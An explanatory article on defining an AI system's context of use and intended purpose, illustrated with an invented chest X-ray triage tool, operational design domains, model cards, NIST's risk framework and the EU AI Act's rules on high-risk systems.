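# Context of use for AI systems: stating it, testing its assumptions, detecting use outside it and anticipating misuse

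## What a context of use is and how a system leaves it

The context of use of an AI system is the combination of tasks, users, inputs, surroundings and procedures in which people use it. For software that reads medical scans, the context includes the kind of scan, the patients, the make of scanner, the staff who see the output and what those staff do next. Developers build and test a system for a particular context, and their test results hold for that context. When conditions later change, or people use the system for other tasks, those results may become a poor guide to how it performs.

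The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or service. A hospital that writes its own software is both provider and deployer. The intended purpose is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system leaves its context of use when it runs under conditions, or on tasks, outside those its provider built and tested it for. This is called out-of-context operation, and it can go on for months without the provider or the deployer noticing.

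### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from ergonomics. In a 1998 standard on office computers, *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined it as the users, tasks and equipment, together with "the physical and social environments in which a product is used". In a note to the definitions, ISO added that the context consists of whatever evaluators treat as given when they measure usability. This description is useful because anything a tester holds fixed is an assumption that may later fail. ISO also cautioned against applying a result where the users, tasks or environments are significantly different, and noted that a short test can miss rare events with large effects.

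Twenty years later, in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), ISO included the social, cultural and organisational environment in the context of use, alongside the technical and physical environment. It also stated that usability is an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The same program can therefore work well in one office and badly in another.

Medical regulation developed a similar idea by asking what a product is for. In the United States, according to a Senate report from the drafting of the 1938 food and drug law, a product's use would determine its legal category. According to a House report on the 1976 medical device law, the government could also consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites both reports in its rule on "intended uses" in the Federal Register (2021). Unlike ergonomics,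 the medical tradition included a party who intends a particular use and is answerable for it.

Both ideas appear in the voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 and is now revising. Under Map, one of its four functions, organisations establish the context before they measure or manage any risk. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), this work should help them check their assumptions about the context of use, recognise when a system is not functioning within its intended context or has left it, and anticipate the risks of use beyond the intended one. NIST's reason is that the people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the others, so a deployer's later actions can undermine a sensible design decision.

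General-purpose products are hard to fit into this scheme. In 1998, ISO advised measuring them in several representative contexts and expecting the results to differ. That advice is harder to follow for a chatbot than for a word processor. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what the most advanced systems can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to them and the other software downstream. The basic distinctions are easier to see in a narrower system.

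### An invented example: ranking chest X-rays

Suppose a company sells a tool to a group of four hospitals. The tool gives each new chest X-ray an urgency score and moves those with high scores to the top of the radiologists' queue. FDA's *Product Classification* describes real products of this type as software to aid the prioritisation and triage of time-sensitive findings.

The provider of the invented tool states the conditions for its use. The patients are adults referred by a family doctor, and the images are frontal views from fixed machines of two named makes. A radiologist reads every image, whatever its score. In the provider's tests, the tool flagged 90% of the urgent images and left 90% of the others unflagged.

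The condition about the radiologist describes a procedure around the software, and much of the safety depends on it. If the tool misses an urgent image, the image keeps its normal place in the queue, but a radiologist still reads it.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Even if the 90% figures are sound, they do not measure whether the hospital group's patients will be better off. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts, shows why. The software moved suspicious images forward for immediate reading only on randomly chosen days, and *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays. Earlier tests had found the software accurate, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that accompanied the trial.

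Prioritisation cut the median reporting time from 47 hours to 34.1, but made no significant difference to the later steps. The median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed scan that follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days with or without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without. Woznitza and colleagues think the likely cause is that the hospitals had little capacity to report at once and to arrange the next scan and appointment. Poor detection does not explain the result, since the software had marked something abnormal for 503 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer.

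An earlier, smaller trial by members of the same team supports that reading. Specialist radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and sent patients straight to a same-day CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The comparison is imperfect because that trial changed the whole pathway and involved no AI ranking. In LungIMPACT, radiologists could see the software's markings on every day of the trial, so it tested only the reordering of the queue, not the value of the AI readings. For the invented hospital group, these results suggest that the tool may help at a hospital with free scanner slots but do nothing at one without them.

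How common the disease is also matters. In LungIMPACT about 0.7% of patients at the Leicester and Nottingham hospitals had lung cancer, against 0.38% at University College London Hospital, which has an established screening programme. Take the invented tool, count lung cancer as the only urgent finding, and send 10,000 patients through it at each rate:

- At 0.7%, 70 patients have cancer and the tool flags 63 of them. It also flags 993 of the 9,930 who do not. About one flag in 17 is a cancer.
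- At 0.38%, 38 patients have cancer and the tool flags about 34. It also flags about 996 of the rest. About one flag in 30 is a cancer.

The tool is equally accurate at both sites, but radiologists at the second see nearly twice as many false alarms for each cancer. Woznitza and colleagues worry that frequent false alarms cause fatigue, in which readers lose trust in the flags.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the users, environments and conditions of a measurement are part of the performance claim itself. Their example is self-driving cars. Companies testing in California reported how often the automated system disengaged, but they chose different vehicles, routes and surroundings, so the rates mix the quality of the car with the difficulty of the road. Similarly, a claim of "90% accurate" is incomplete without a place and a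 population, which is one reason NIST's *Map* guidance opens with the remark that highly accurate systems can cause harm.

### Four ways out of the context

**The inputs or surroundings differ.** The group takes over a fifth hospital and installs the tool in its emergency department, where staff use portable machines to X-ray patients who are lying down, and some patients are children. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the system was built on, such as a child's X-ray.

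One odd image does not shift a whole year's data. The data can shift even when each image resembles those in the training set, for example if the new hospital sends far more elderly patients with heart failure. The setting can also differ while the images stay the same, as when the new hospital has no radiologist on duty at night.

A change of site can affect a single product's performance more on some tasks than on others. The trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a test of chest X-ray models on 1,092 external images. One model detected every case of pneumothorax (air around the lung) but only 55% of cases of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and the gap between its internal and external results differed from finding to finding.

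**The context can change after release**, even if the four original hospitals keep using the tool as the provider described. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists the usual causes as changes in the patient population, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* adds changes in how common a disease is and in treatment guidelines. Some of these changes alter the right answer without altering the images. If the hospitals decide that a smaller lung nodule now counts as urgent, a ranking that was correct becomes wrong for the same image. A test before release can expose a mismatch with a new site, but not a change that happens later.

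**People use the tool for something else in good faith.** A night doctor sees that an X-ray carries no flag, takes this to mean the lungs are clear, and sends the patient home. But the tool is meant only to rank images, not to rule out disease. The FDA warned of a similar problem in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter about software that flags brain scans with a suspected blockage of a large artery. Information from real-world use suggested that doctors and hospitals might not know the software was for triage only. The FDA explained that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage and that some products do not cover every artery in the brain. The letter gives no count of such cases, so it does not show how common they are.

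This is reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that a provider can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The word "misuse" sounds like blame, which is unfair to the night doctor. ISO chose the term "use error" over "user error" to avoid implying that the person is at fault.

**Someone uses the tool to do harm (malicious misuse).** A clerk with access to the archive runs old X-rays of local politicians through the tool, looking for signs of serious illness to use for blackmail. The tool may make no errors, and greater accuracy makes it more useful to the clerk.

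| Way of leaving the context | In the X-ray example | Do the images look unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or surroundings differ | Portable machines and children at a fifth hospital | Often, but not if only the staffing differs |
| The world changes after release | New criteria for what counts as urgent | Only if the change reaches the images |
| Good-faith use for something else | A doctor treats "no flag" as "healthy" | Usually not |
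| Use to do harm | A clerk searches for material for blackmail | Usually not |

Most of these departures can happen together, and one often causes another. A new scanner is a change after release that also produces different inputs. A shortage of radiologists is a change in the world that pushes tired doctors towards relying on the absence of a flag. A single act by one person cannot be both in good faith and malicious, because the two differ in intent, but a hospital could experience both kinds of act in the same week. The last column suggests that checking only the images will miss many of these departures.

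### Context failures and ordinary errors

The invented tool fails to flag one urgent image in ten even when everybody uses it as the provider described. It makes an ordinary error when it misses a pneumothorax on a referred adult's frontal image, from a listed machine, with a radiologist working through the queue. The provider's tests counted errors like this, and the hospitals accepted the rate when they bought the tool. If the patient is a child, the same miss is a context failure, because the one-in-ten figure doesn't cover children. The mistake may be no worse for the patient, but the true rate for children could be one in ten or one in two.

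*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people often confuse: the operating conditions the designers specified, the range of data the model learned from, and the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. The last two do not always match, because a model can be right about an input unlike anything in its training data and wrong about a typical one.

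*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also distinguishes a region inside the design conditions that the training data fail to cover. The provider of the X-ray tool specified "adults", but suppose its training data included almost nobody with a severely curved spine. An X-ray of an adult with this condition would be within the intended purpose but still out-of-distribution. The hospital would have followed the instructions, so it would be up to the provider to collect more data or narrow the statement of intended purpose. For the children's X-rays, by contrast, the hospital should stop using the tool or have it tested on children first.

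Leaving the familiar range does not always do damage. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, distinguish a shift that a statistical test can detect, a shift in information the model uses, and a shift that makes its results worse. To show that these can occur separately, they altered two classifiers' internal representations of chest X-rays while keeping the outputs the same to within a tiny rounding error. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

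## Writing down the conditions a system is built for

The purpose of the invented X-ray tool is to help radiologists find urgent images sooner. A hospital could not tell from this purpose alone whether the tool may rank a child's X-ray. The provider also has to state conditions that someone can check against actual use in the hospital, such as the patient's age, the make of the X-ray machine and who reads the image.

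### From a purpose to a list of conditions

A provider can get from the sentence to the list in five steps:

1. Name the task and the output narrowly. The X-ray tool orders a queue and does not diagnose.
2. Name the people involved: who sees the output, whose data go in, and what staff do next.
3. Describe the setting, including the equipment and the working hours.
4. Replace each general word with a range or a list. "Standard images" becomes "frontal views from fixed machines of two named makes".
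5. Beside each limit, write the assumption behind it and what lies beyond it.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrates the fourth step with an example from automated driving. It starts from the requirement that a car take the "appropriate" lane for a coming turn, which is too vague to measure. The matching safety requirement sets a measurable limit by forbidding the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

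Khlaaf keeps the two requirements apart because a system can do what its makers intended and still hurt someone. The X-ray tool has this problem too, because every image it moves up the queue makes others wait longer. Its description therefore also needs a limit on how long an unflagged image may wait.

For the other steps, teams can draw on the Playbook, a set of suggested actions that accompanies NIST's risk management framework. Under the Map function, NIST suggests that they record:

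- the types of users and what they expect from the system
- the intended, prospective and actual settings of deployment, with their laws, social norms and geography
- the operating environment, including other data and AI systems that the system depends on and its connections to outside networks
- the system's knowledge limits, and how people will use and oversee its output
- "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for using an approved product for something else, especially in high-risk settings
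- settings, environments and conditions outside the intended use.

NIST also suggests that teams ask whether a method without AI would do the job and whether the context is narrow enough to manage. It advises them to consider limiting how long a system runs between retrainings, which in effect limits how long the description stays valid. It also recommends involving end users and specialists from other fields, because a mixed team is more likely to uncover unstated assumptions.

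The Playbook is useful for reminding a team of topics it has forgotten. But it sets no thresholds, so one team could write "adults" and another "aged 18 or over, standing, frontal view", and both would have followed the advice.

### The revision of NIST's framework

On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, the successor to the 2023 version (NIST, 2026). According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, so organisations that already follow the first version will not have to change much. It adds material on generative and agentic systems and clarifies organisations' roles. The comment period ends on 8 February 2027.

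The suggestions above still stand for now, because NIST plans to update the Playbook after it has revised the framework. Some may change, including the Map guidance that asks for demographically diverse teams. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

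The draft is now called the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework, but its subject is the same. In a guide for its examiners, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, explains that "Super Intelligence" covers the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential (OCC, 2026). The guide cites an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026.

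### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles use a stricter description called an operational design domain, which lists the conditions under which a system is designed to work, with limits that people or software can check. For a car, the list may restrict the roads, the weather and the time of day. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, and the list makes that difference clear before anyone turns the system on.

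*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that a full description of operating conditions has two parts. The first is the set of parameters with their permitted ranges, such as a car's speed. The second is the set of relations between parameters. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. A list of ranges alone would permit a sharp turn at top speed, because each value is acceptable on its own. Experts often find the ranges easy to state but the relations hard.

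The idea has since moved beyond cars. Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies a similar definition to any AI-based system. Khlaaf proposed a general version in March 2023, in the paper that supplied the lane example. That paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without asking where people will operate it. For general-purpose models, this makes risk intractable to assess, because there are too many possible applications and associated risks to examine.

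Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended application separately, as aviation authorities do when they approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Those authorities have no standard procedure for approving vehicles in general. To guide each assessment, Khlaaf offers five categories, which organisations can extend.

| Category | Subcategories include | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
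| Application or domain | Health, law, finance, transport, education | Health |
| Users and agents | End users, people the model assesses, data owners, data labellers, humans in the loop | Radiologists, patients, the staff who labelled the training images |
| Vector (where harm or attack can enter) | Sensors, data, model, software infrastructure, interface, deployment | X-ray machines, the image archive, the queue on the screen |
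| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, pregnancy, language, race, sex | Age, sex, disability |
| Assets | Computing, data, tools, staff, money | The archive, radiologists' time |

The second category raises the question of what role a person plays in oversight. Khlaaf adopts a list of nine roles that a human in the loop may play, from correcting the system to being a "warm body", and objects that developers often include a person without stating which role they mean. For the X-ray tool, "a radiologist is involved" is a much weaker statement than "a radiologist reads every image".

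The categories indicate where hazards may lie but do not set limits. Some also cannot be used to restrict operation in the way road conditions can. A car can be designed not to drive in heavy rain, but a hospital cannot reasonably turn away patients of one ethnic origin because the training data include few of them. For protected characteristics, it is usually more sensible to fill a gap by collecting more data than to narrow the permitted range. Khlaaf's paper reports no trial of its proposal and does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard.

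Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), writing from the train manufacturer Alstom in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, say that railways use AI only for functions that are not critical to safety. They point to a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which defines an operational design domain for rail and sets out how to maintain one. One of its stated purposes is to work out which sensors or data a system needs to detect that it has left its expected conditions.

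Their example of a finished description comes from a system that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits for the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction and to be off-centre by up to 5 millimetres. A computer can check each photograph against all of these limits.

A model may not be accurate enough even when its limits are well chosen. For the most critical railway functions, the tolerable rate is less than one hazard in 100 million hours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the usual target for AI models at 80% to 99% accuracy. A model that checked one image a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 mistakes an hour, though not all would be dangerous. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also warn that engineers may have to revise the description after each retraining, which is slow and expensive. Like Khlaaf, they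 argue a position and report no test of whether written limits reduce accidents.

### The X-ray tool's conditions in a table

The X-ray tool's description can follow the weld example, but it has to cover the staff as well as the images. The limits below are invented, and lung cancer is the only urgent finding, as in the earlier calculation.

| Attribute | Permitted range | Assumption behind it | How a breach would show |
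|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 18 or over on the day of the X-ray | The provider trained and tested the tool on adults | Date of birth in the image file |
| View and position | Frontal, patient standing | Organs look different in patients who are lying down | View recorded in the file, if staff entered it correctly |
| Machine | Fixed, from two named makes, with listed software versions | Other machines process images differently | Make and model in the file; an unlisted update may not show |
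| Source of referral | Family doctors only | Emergency patients have a different mix of diseases | Referral code in the hospital's records |
| Share of patients with cancer | 0.3% to 1% over three months | Radiologists will tolerate the resulting false alarms | Final diagnoses, many weeks later |
| Meaning of "urgent" | The hospitals' written criteria on the release date | The training labels followed the same criteria | Only if someone compares the old and new criteria |
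| Reading | A radiologist reads every image within three working days | A missed urgent image will still reach a doctor in time | Unread images older than three days |
| Use of the output | Ordering the queue only | Staff do not treat a missing flag as a sign of health | Patients sent home before a radiologist's report |

Software could check the first three rows before it ranks an image, though checks during operation have weaknesses. Checking the referral and reading rows requires a link to other hospital records. The last row is harder to check. A doctor may have good reasons to send a patient home early, so a breach would show only as a pattern that someone has to investigate.

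The range for cancer prevalence comes from a judgement about radiologists' workload. With the tool's 90% sensitivity and specificity, about one flag in 12 is a cancer when 1% of patients have the disease, and about one in 38 when 0.3% do. If radiologists would start ignoring the flags when only one in 30 is a cancer, the provider should raise the lower limit of the range.

The third column is the easiest to leave out, but hospitals need it when they want to change something. Suppose the group decides to buy a third make of scanner. Staff can see from the permitted range that the new scanner is not on the list, but they need the assumption to know that they should check whether its image processing changes the tool's results.

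### Deriving conditions from data

Experts wrote the limits for the weld system, and a provider's staff could write most of the X-ray table. In some systems, the relations between conditions are too complicated for people to write down, or the system is old and nobody recorded the conditions. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have developed a method that derives the limits from records of past operation.

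Each record is a point with one coordinate per condition, such as altitude or speed. The method gives every record a score that is 1 at the record itself and fades with distance. For a single condition, the score is

a(x) = exp(−d² / 2w²)

where d is the distance from the record and w is a width. A situation one width away scores 0.61, and one three widths away scores 0.01. With several conditions, the method divides each squared distance by its own squared width and adds the results.

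The width of each zone depends on how crowded the data are around its record. A record with close neighbours gets a wide zone, so that the zones join up. The maximum width is the typical gap between neighbours multiplied by the square root of the natural logarithm of the number of records, or about 2.6 gaps for 1,000 records. An isolated record gets a much narrower zone, since one observation is weak evidence about the conditions around it.

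The method then combines the scores from all N records:

A(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

A situation one width away from each of two records scores 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85, which is higher than its score from either record alone.

If engineers have examples known to lie outside the intended conditions, the method next shrinks the zones nearest to them until each example scores below a chosen ceiling. It then uses genuine records held back from the earlier steps to set the score a situation needs to count as inside. Engineers can choose, for example, to wrongly exclude at most 10% of future genuine situations, but this limit is guaranteed only if those situations come from the same source as the records.

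Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial regions whose true boundaries they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. For each method, they measured the overlap with the true region as the shared area divided by the combined area. On a banana-shaped region, the new method reached an overlap of 0.78 and the convex hull 0.34. Several established statistical methods also follow curved boundaries, and in two dimensions the new method came close to the best of them but did not clearly beat it.

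They then used data for a future aircraft collision avoidance system, which has one component for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. They built the boundaries from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, and tested each on a million further points with known answers.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted points that truly lay inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| The same share if the method accepted every point | 79% | 74% |
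| Share of the true inside points that it accepted | 59% | 46% |

*Results with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of genuine records.*

The method rarely accepted points outside the permitted range, but it rejected about half of the points inside it. The records did not cover large parts of that range, and the method treats unrecorded conditions as outside. Wrongly rejecting a point is the better kind of error for a safety boundary, but an aircraft system that kept falsely reporting that it had left its permitted conditions would be hard to use.

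In a separate test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical data and measured how much of it each method wrongly included. The convex hull accepted 55% of the points there, and the new method accepted 4%. When the researchers gave the new method examples from the region as known exclusions, it accepted about 0.6%.

The method did badly on an artificial region with five conditions and few records. Its overlap with the true region was at most 0.03 with the standard widths and a fixed threshold, but reached 0.59 with a narrower setting. The X-ray table has eight attributes, so a provider with a small archive should be wary of the standard settings.

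Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that the method sets the boundary by where data are dense, not by where the system is safe. If the hospitals had ignored the instructions for a year and filled the archive with images from portable machines, the method would include portable machines in the permitted conditions. It would also miss the rule that a radiologist reads every image, unless someone had recorded that as data. The researchers offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement and have not tested it on mislabelled records or on operating data that differ from the development data.

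### Documents that carry the description to others

The people who install a system often did not build it, so the description has to come with the product. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the best-known format, the model card, in 2019. It is a short public document about a trained model. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints its nine sections. The section on intended use has entries for the primary uses, the primary users and the out-of-scope uses.

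Later guidance has expanded the third entry. According to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), it should list applications the model was not designed for and potential misuse, name similar technologies or contexts that might cause confusion, and suggest more suitable models where they exist. For the X-ray tool, the card could name software that detects disease, explain that this tool only ranks images, and direct readers to a product intended for diagnosis.

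Many cards leave out out-of-scope uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. With a sample of 100, chance could move that figure by about ten percentage points either way. The share of cards that give a limit anyone could check may be lower, because a card can mention out-of-scope uses without giving one. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that the most downloaded models had longer cards, but longer cards do not necessarily set clearer limits.

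The format itself also has a gap. *Building Trust* (2024) points out that the intended use section covers who should use a model and for what, but not how. The paper also proposes a statement of scope in which a provider lists problems it does not intend to fix, such as a language model's weakness to prompt injection (instructions hidden in its input that divert it from its task). The list is useful, but it gives "out of scope" a second meaning. A deployer needs to know whether the phrase marks a use to avoid or a defect that will remain in permitted uses.

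A model card also covers only the model, whereas a system card includes the filters, interfaces and other software around it. NIST's resources include a system card format that Meta published in 2021. The wider scope matters for the X-ray tool because the same model would be far more dangerous in a product that removed unflagged images from the queue.

NIST's own templates for public documentation cover datasets and models, but not yet whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) left systems out of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft that NIST released in July, because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems when it commented on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level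 guidance*.

The basic template for models has eight fields. Only the field that identifies the model is required. The governance field is recommended, and the other six, including intended use, are optional, so a document could conform to the template without stating what the model is for. If a document does contain information about intended use, that information must appear in the intended use field, which helps readers find it. Providers may also use this field to name applications for which the model is known to be unsuitable. Amironesei and Dunietz advise providers to match the stated uses to the evidence in the evaluation field, which would reveal, for example, that a model claimed to work for children had been tested only on adults.

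The draft keeps its basic template loose so that it can suit every kind of model. A more detailed default profile adds requirements, and any organisation may write a stricter profile for its own field. A medical profile, for example, could require a statement of intended use. The draft also notes that longer documents are harder to read and keep up to date. It is voluntary and may change. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the result to a standards organisation. Whether a written limit also reduces the provider's legal responsibility depends on the law that governs the product.

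### Conditions that nobody can list in full

Developers often choose machine learning because they cannot write complete rules. If a radiologist could specify in code what every collapsed lung looks like, an ordinary program could detect them. It may therefore seem pointless to demand a complete list of conditions for a system chosen mainly because it works without one.

That objection is too strong, because a list of conditions can be much coarser than the task. Anyone can check that the patient is an adult and that the machine is one of those listed, even though nobody can define a collapsed lung in terms of pixels. Similarly, the weld system's experts could limit the angle of the photograph without being able to write rules for recognising every defect.

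Unusual cases can still fall within coarse limits. The adult with the severely curved spine meets every condition in the X-ray table, and so does an adult with a pacemaker or a missing lung. Adding a row for each feature soon stops helping, because patients can have several features at once. Suppose several features each occur in 5% of patients, independently of the others. In 10,000 test images, the provider can expect about 25 with any given pair of features, about one with any given three, and probably none with any given four. The provider could list a combination of three or four features as permitted, but it would have almost no evidence that the tool works on patients who have it.

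Writing down these conditions is harder for systems that accept any text. NIST contrasts an open-ended chatbot on the public internet, where both the task and the setting vary, with one that gives template answers along a set path. The second chatbot's risks are easier to map, but it lacks most of the flexibility people want from a language model. Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per application keeps more of that flexibility. It works for a bank that deploys a model for three known tasks, but less well for a provider whose customers keep inventing new uses.

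Another option is to limit what a system may do instead of what it may receive. The first of sixteen components in the OCC's guide for bank examiners is a defined purpose and permitted use, which covers the actions a system or agent may carry out. According to the guide, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank can list the few actions its agent may take even though it cannot list every message a customer might send. A permitted action can still be wrong in a situation nobody foresaw, such as when the agent issues a refund to a thief.

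The X-ray tool's most valuable condition works similarly. Requiring a radiologist to read every image protects the patient with the curved spine, even though nobody thought to list that patient, but only while the hospital has enough radiologists to do it.

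## Who fixes the intended purpose, and whether a disclaimer limits it

The provider of the invented X-ray tool wrote that the tool only orders a queue. If a hospital uses it to decide which patients can go home, the provider will want to cite that sentence, but how far the sentence protects the provider depends on the law. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and uses a system's intended purpose to decide whether it is high-risk.

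The Act can classify a system as high-risk in two ways. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law. Or the provider may intend it for a use the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or access to education. The X-ray tool would probably qualify in the first way, because most diagnostic software needs an independent assessment. An office chatbot could qualify only in the second. Providers therefore have a legal reason to describe the purpose narrowly, although advertising it broadly may bring more sales.

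### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines terms in Article 3, covers risk management in Article 9 and divides duties between companies in Article 25. Under Article 3(12), the evidence for the intended purpose is what the provider says in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, other statements and the technical documentation.

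This list includes only evidence from the provider, not customers' actual behaviour. Advertising counts as much as the manual. If the X-ray company limits the tool to sorting a queue in its instructions but promises in its brochure that doctors can safely discharge unflagged patients, both documents are evidence of purpose.

Article 3(13) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The test in Recital 65, part of the Act's preamble, is whether "readily predictable human behaviour" would lead to the use, given the particular system's characteristics. The night doctor who takes a missing flag as a sign of health fits this description well.

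The clerk searching for blackmail material is a harder case. The definition in Article 3(13) does not mention motive, so it could cover malicious misuse that a provider can predict. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse.

Article 9 sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must do about each kind of use.

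| Provider's task | Intended use | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and analyse the risks | Required | Not mentioned at this step |
| Estimate and evaluate the risks | Required | Required |
| Adopt measures against the risks | Required | Unclear from the wording |
| Test that the system performs consistently | Required | Not mentioned |
| Describe risky circumstances in the instructions | Expected under Recital 65 | Expected under Recital 65 |

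The third row is unclear because Article 9 ties the measures to the risks identified at the first step, which covers only intended use. But a later paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps, as far as technically feasible. Under Recital 65, providers should also take measures against foreseeable misuse. The wider reading, in which the measures must cover such misuse, is more convincing because it would serve little purpose to make a provider evaluate a risk it could then ignore.

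The duty, however, covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Under Recital 65, providers should not have to give a system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, but they are encouraged to consider it. The X-ray company could meet much of the duty by replacing the blank space beside an unflagged image with the words "not yet read". It would also have to warn hospitals that a missing flag does not rule out disease.

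### Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the Commission's draft guidelines

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret the Act's high-risk rules. Paragraph 10 repeats the Act's definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe the system's functions and every context they have in mind, leaving no ambiguity about its scope.

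Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system would then be high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including its contracts and usage policy.

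Suppose a company sells an office assistant, and a recruiter uses it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is normally a high-risk use. Four versions of the company's materials would lead to different results:

| What the company's materials contain | Likely result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|
| "Works for any business task", with no mention of hiring | High-risk, because the purpose includes hiring |
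| Terms that forbid hiring, beside a website that shows a recruiter ranking applicants | High-risk, because the website undermines the terms |
| The same clear exclusion of hiring in the terms, manual, website and sales talks | Not high-risk because of hiring |
| A narrow description: the assistant summarises meetings | Not high-risk because of hiring, since the company does not present it as broadly applicable |

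The recruiter does the same thing each time, but the ranking is part of the intended purpose in the first two cases and outside it in the last two. A disclaimer can therefore limit the intended purpose, but only if the provider's other materials are consistent with it.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads paragraph 12 as in effect creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It expects many providers to struggle to rebut this presumption because they advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. DLA Piper also says that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines the intended purpose as the one the provider intends.

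A developer's usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with its models, often permits a risky use on certain conditions. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review. A recruiter who used a model to rank applicants and reviewed every ranking would have complied. Such a policy restricts how customers carry out a high-risk use but does not exclude it, so it would probably not satisfy paragraph 12.

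A provider can also avoid the high-risk category by limiting what the system does. As DLA Piper explains, a system intended for a listed use can be exempt if it meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. To qualify, it must also not materially influence the decision or profile people. A tool that finds duplicate CVs could qualify, but one that scores applicants would generally not. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

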